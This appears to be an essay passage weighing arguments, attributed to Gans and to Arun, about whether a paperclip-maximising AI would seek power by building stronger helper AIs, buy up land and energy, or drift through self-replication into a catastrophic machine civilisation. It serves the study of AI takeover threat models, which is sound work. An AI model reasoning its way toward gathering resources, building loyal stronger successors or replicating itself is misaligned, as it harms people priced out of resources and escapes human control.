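A paperclip AI might have a control problem of its own. In Gans's initial model, the strongest agent can take everything from weaker ones. The AI starts without that power and could gain it only by building a stronger AI whose goal is to gain power, not make paperclips. This specialist would keep whatever it took, including the resources of the AI that built it. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it would not build the specialist. It could still build research assistants, because it could withhold resources from them.

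Gans concludes that such an AI would acquire resources only through voluntary trade and could not make people worse off. But voluntary trade could still make people worse off, because an AI that bought up land and energy could raise their prices beyond what people could afford. The claim that the AI would only trade assumes that it can improve itself only by creating other AIs with narrower goals, and that it cannot make a more powerful AI loyal to it. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can upgrade itself and keep its original goal.

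The result also depends on the risk of disloyalty being very high. Suppose the AI can make a million paperclips alone, a billion with a powerful helper that stays loyal, and none if the helper is disloyal. If the AI cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should build the helper whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in a thousand. Rivals could make it even less cautious, because another AI might build a powerful helper first.

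Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *Let's make paperclips!* that once such machines had spread, natural selection would take over unless there was a central authority. Machines that devoted slightly more of their resources to copying themselves and slightly less to making paperclips would leave more descendants. If one machine in a million belonged to a line that multiplied 10 percent faster per generation, that line would make up half the population after about 145 generations. Paperclip-making might survive for a while as a useless inherited behavior.

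With a central authority, the machines would be more like the cells of one body. They would cooperate, but copying errors would still produce rogue machines, as mutations produce cancers. The authority would destroy many of these and tolerate others when removing them would take more resources than it saved.

This drift would undermine the goal without limiting the use of resources. Machines selected for copying themselves would still need metal and energy, and Arun accepts that a civilisation of such machines would be catastrophic for people if it were indifferent to them. His argument also requires copies to vary and pass on their differences, but software can be copied exactly and checked for errors, so an AI might prevent much of the drift. If it could also give its own goal to stronger machines without error, it would have no reason to avoid building the helpers in Gans's model.
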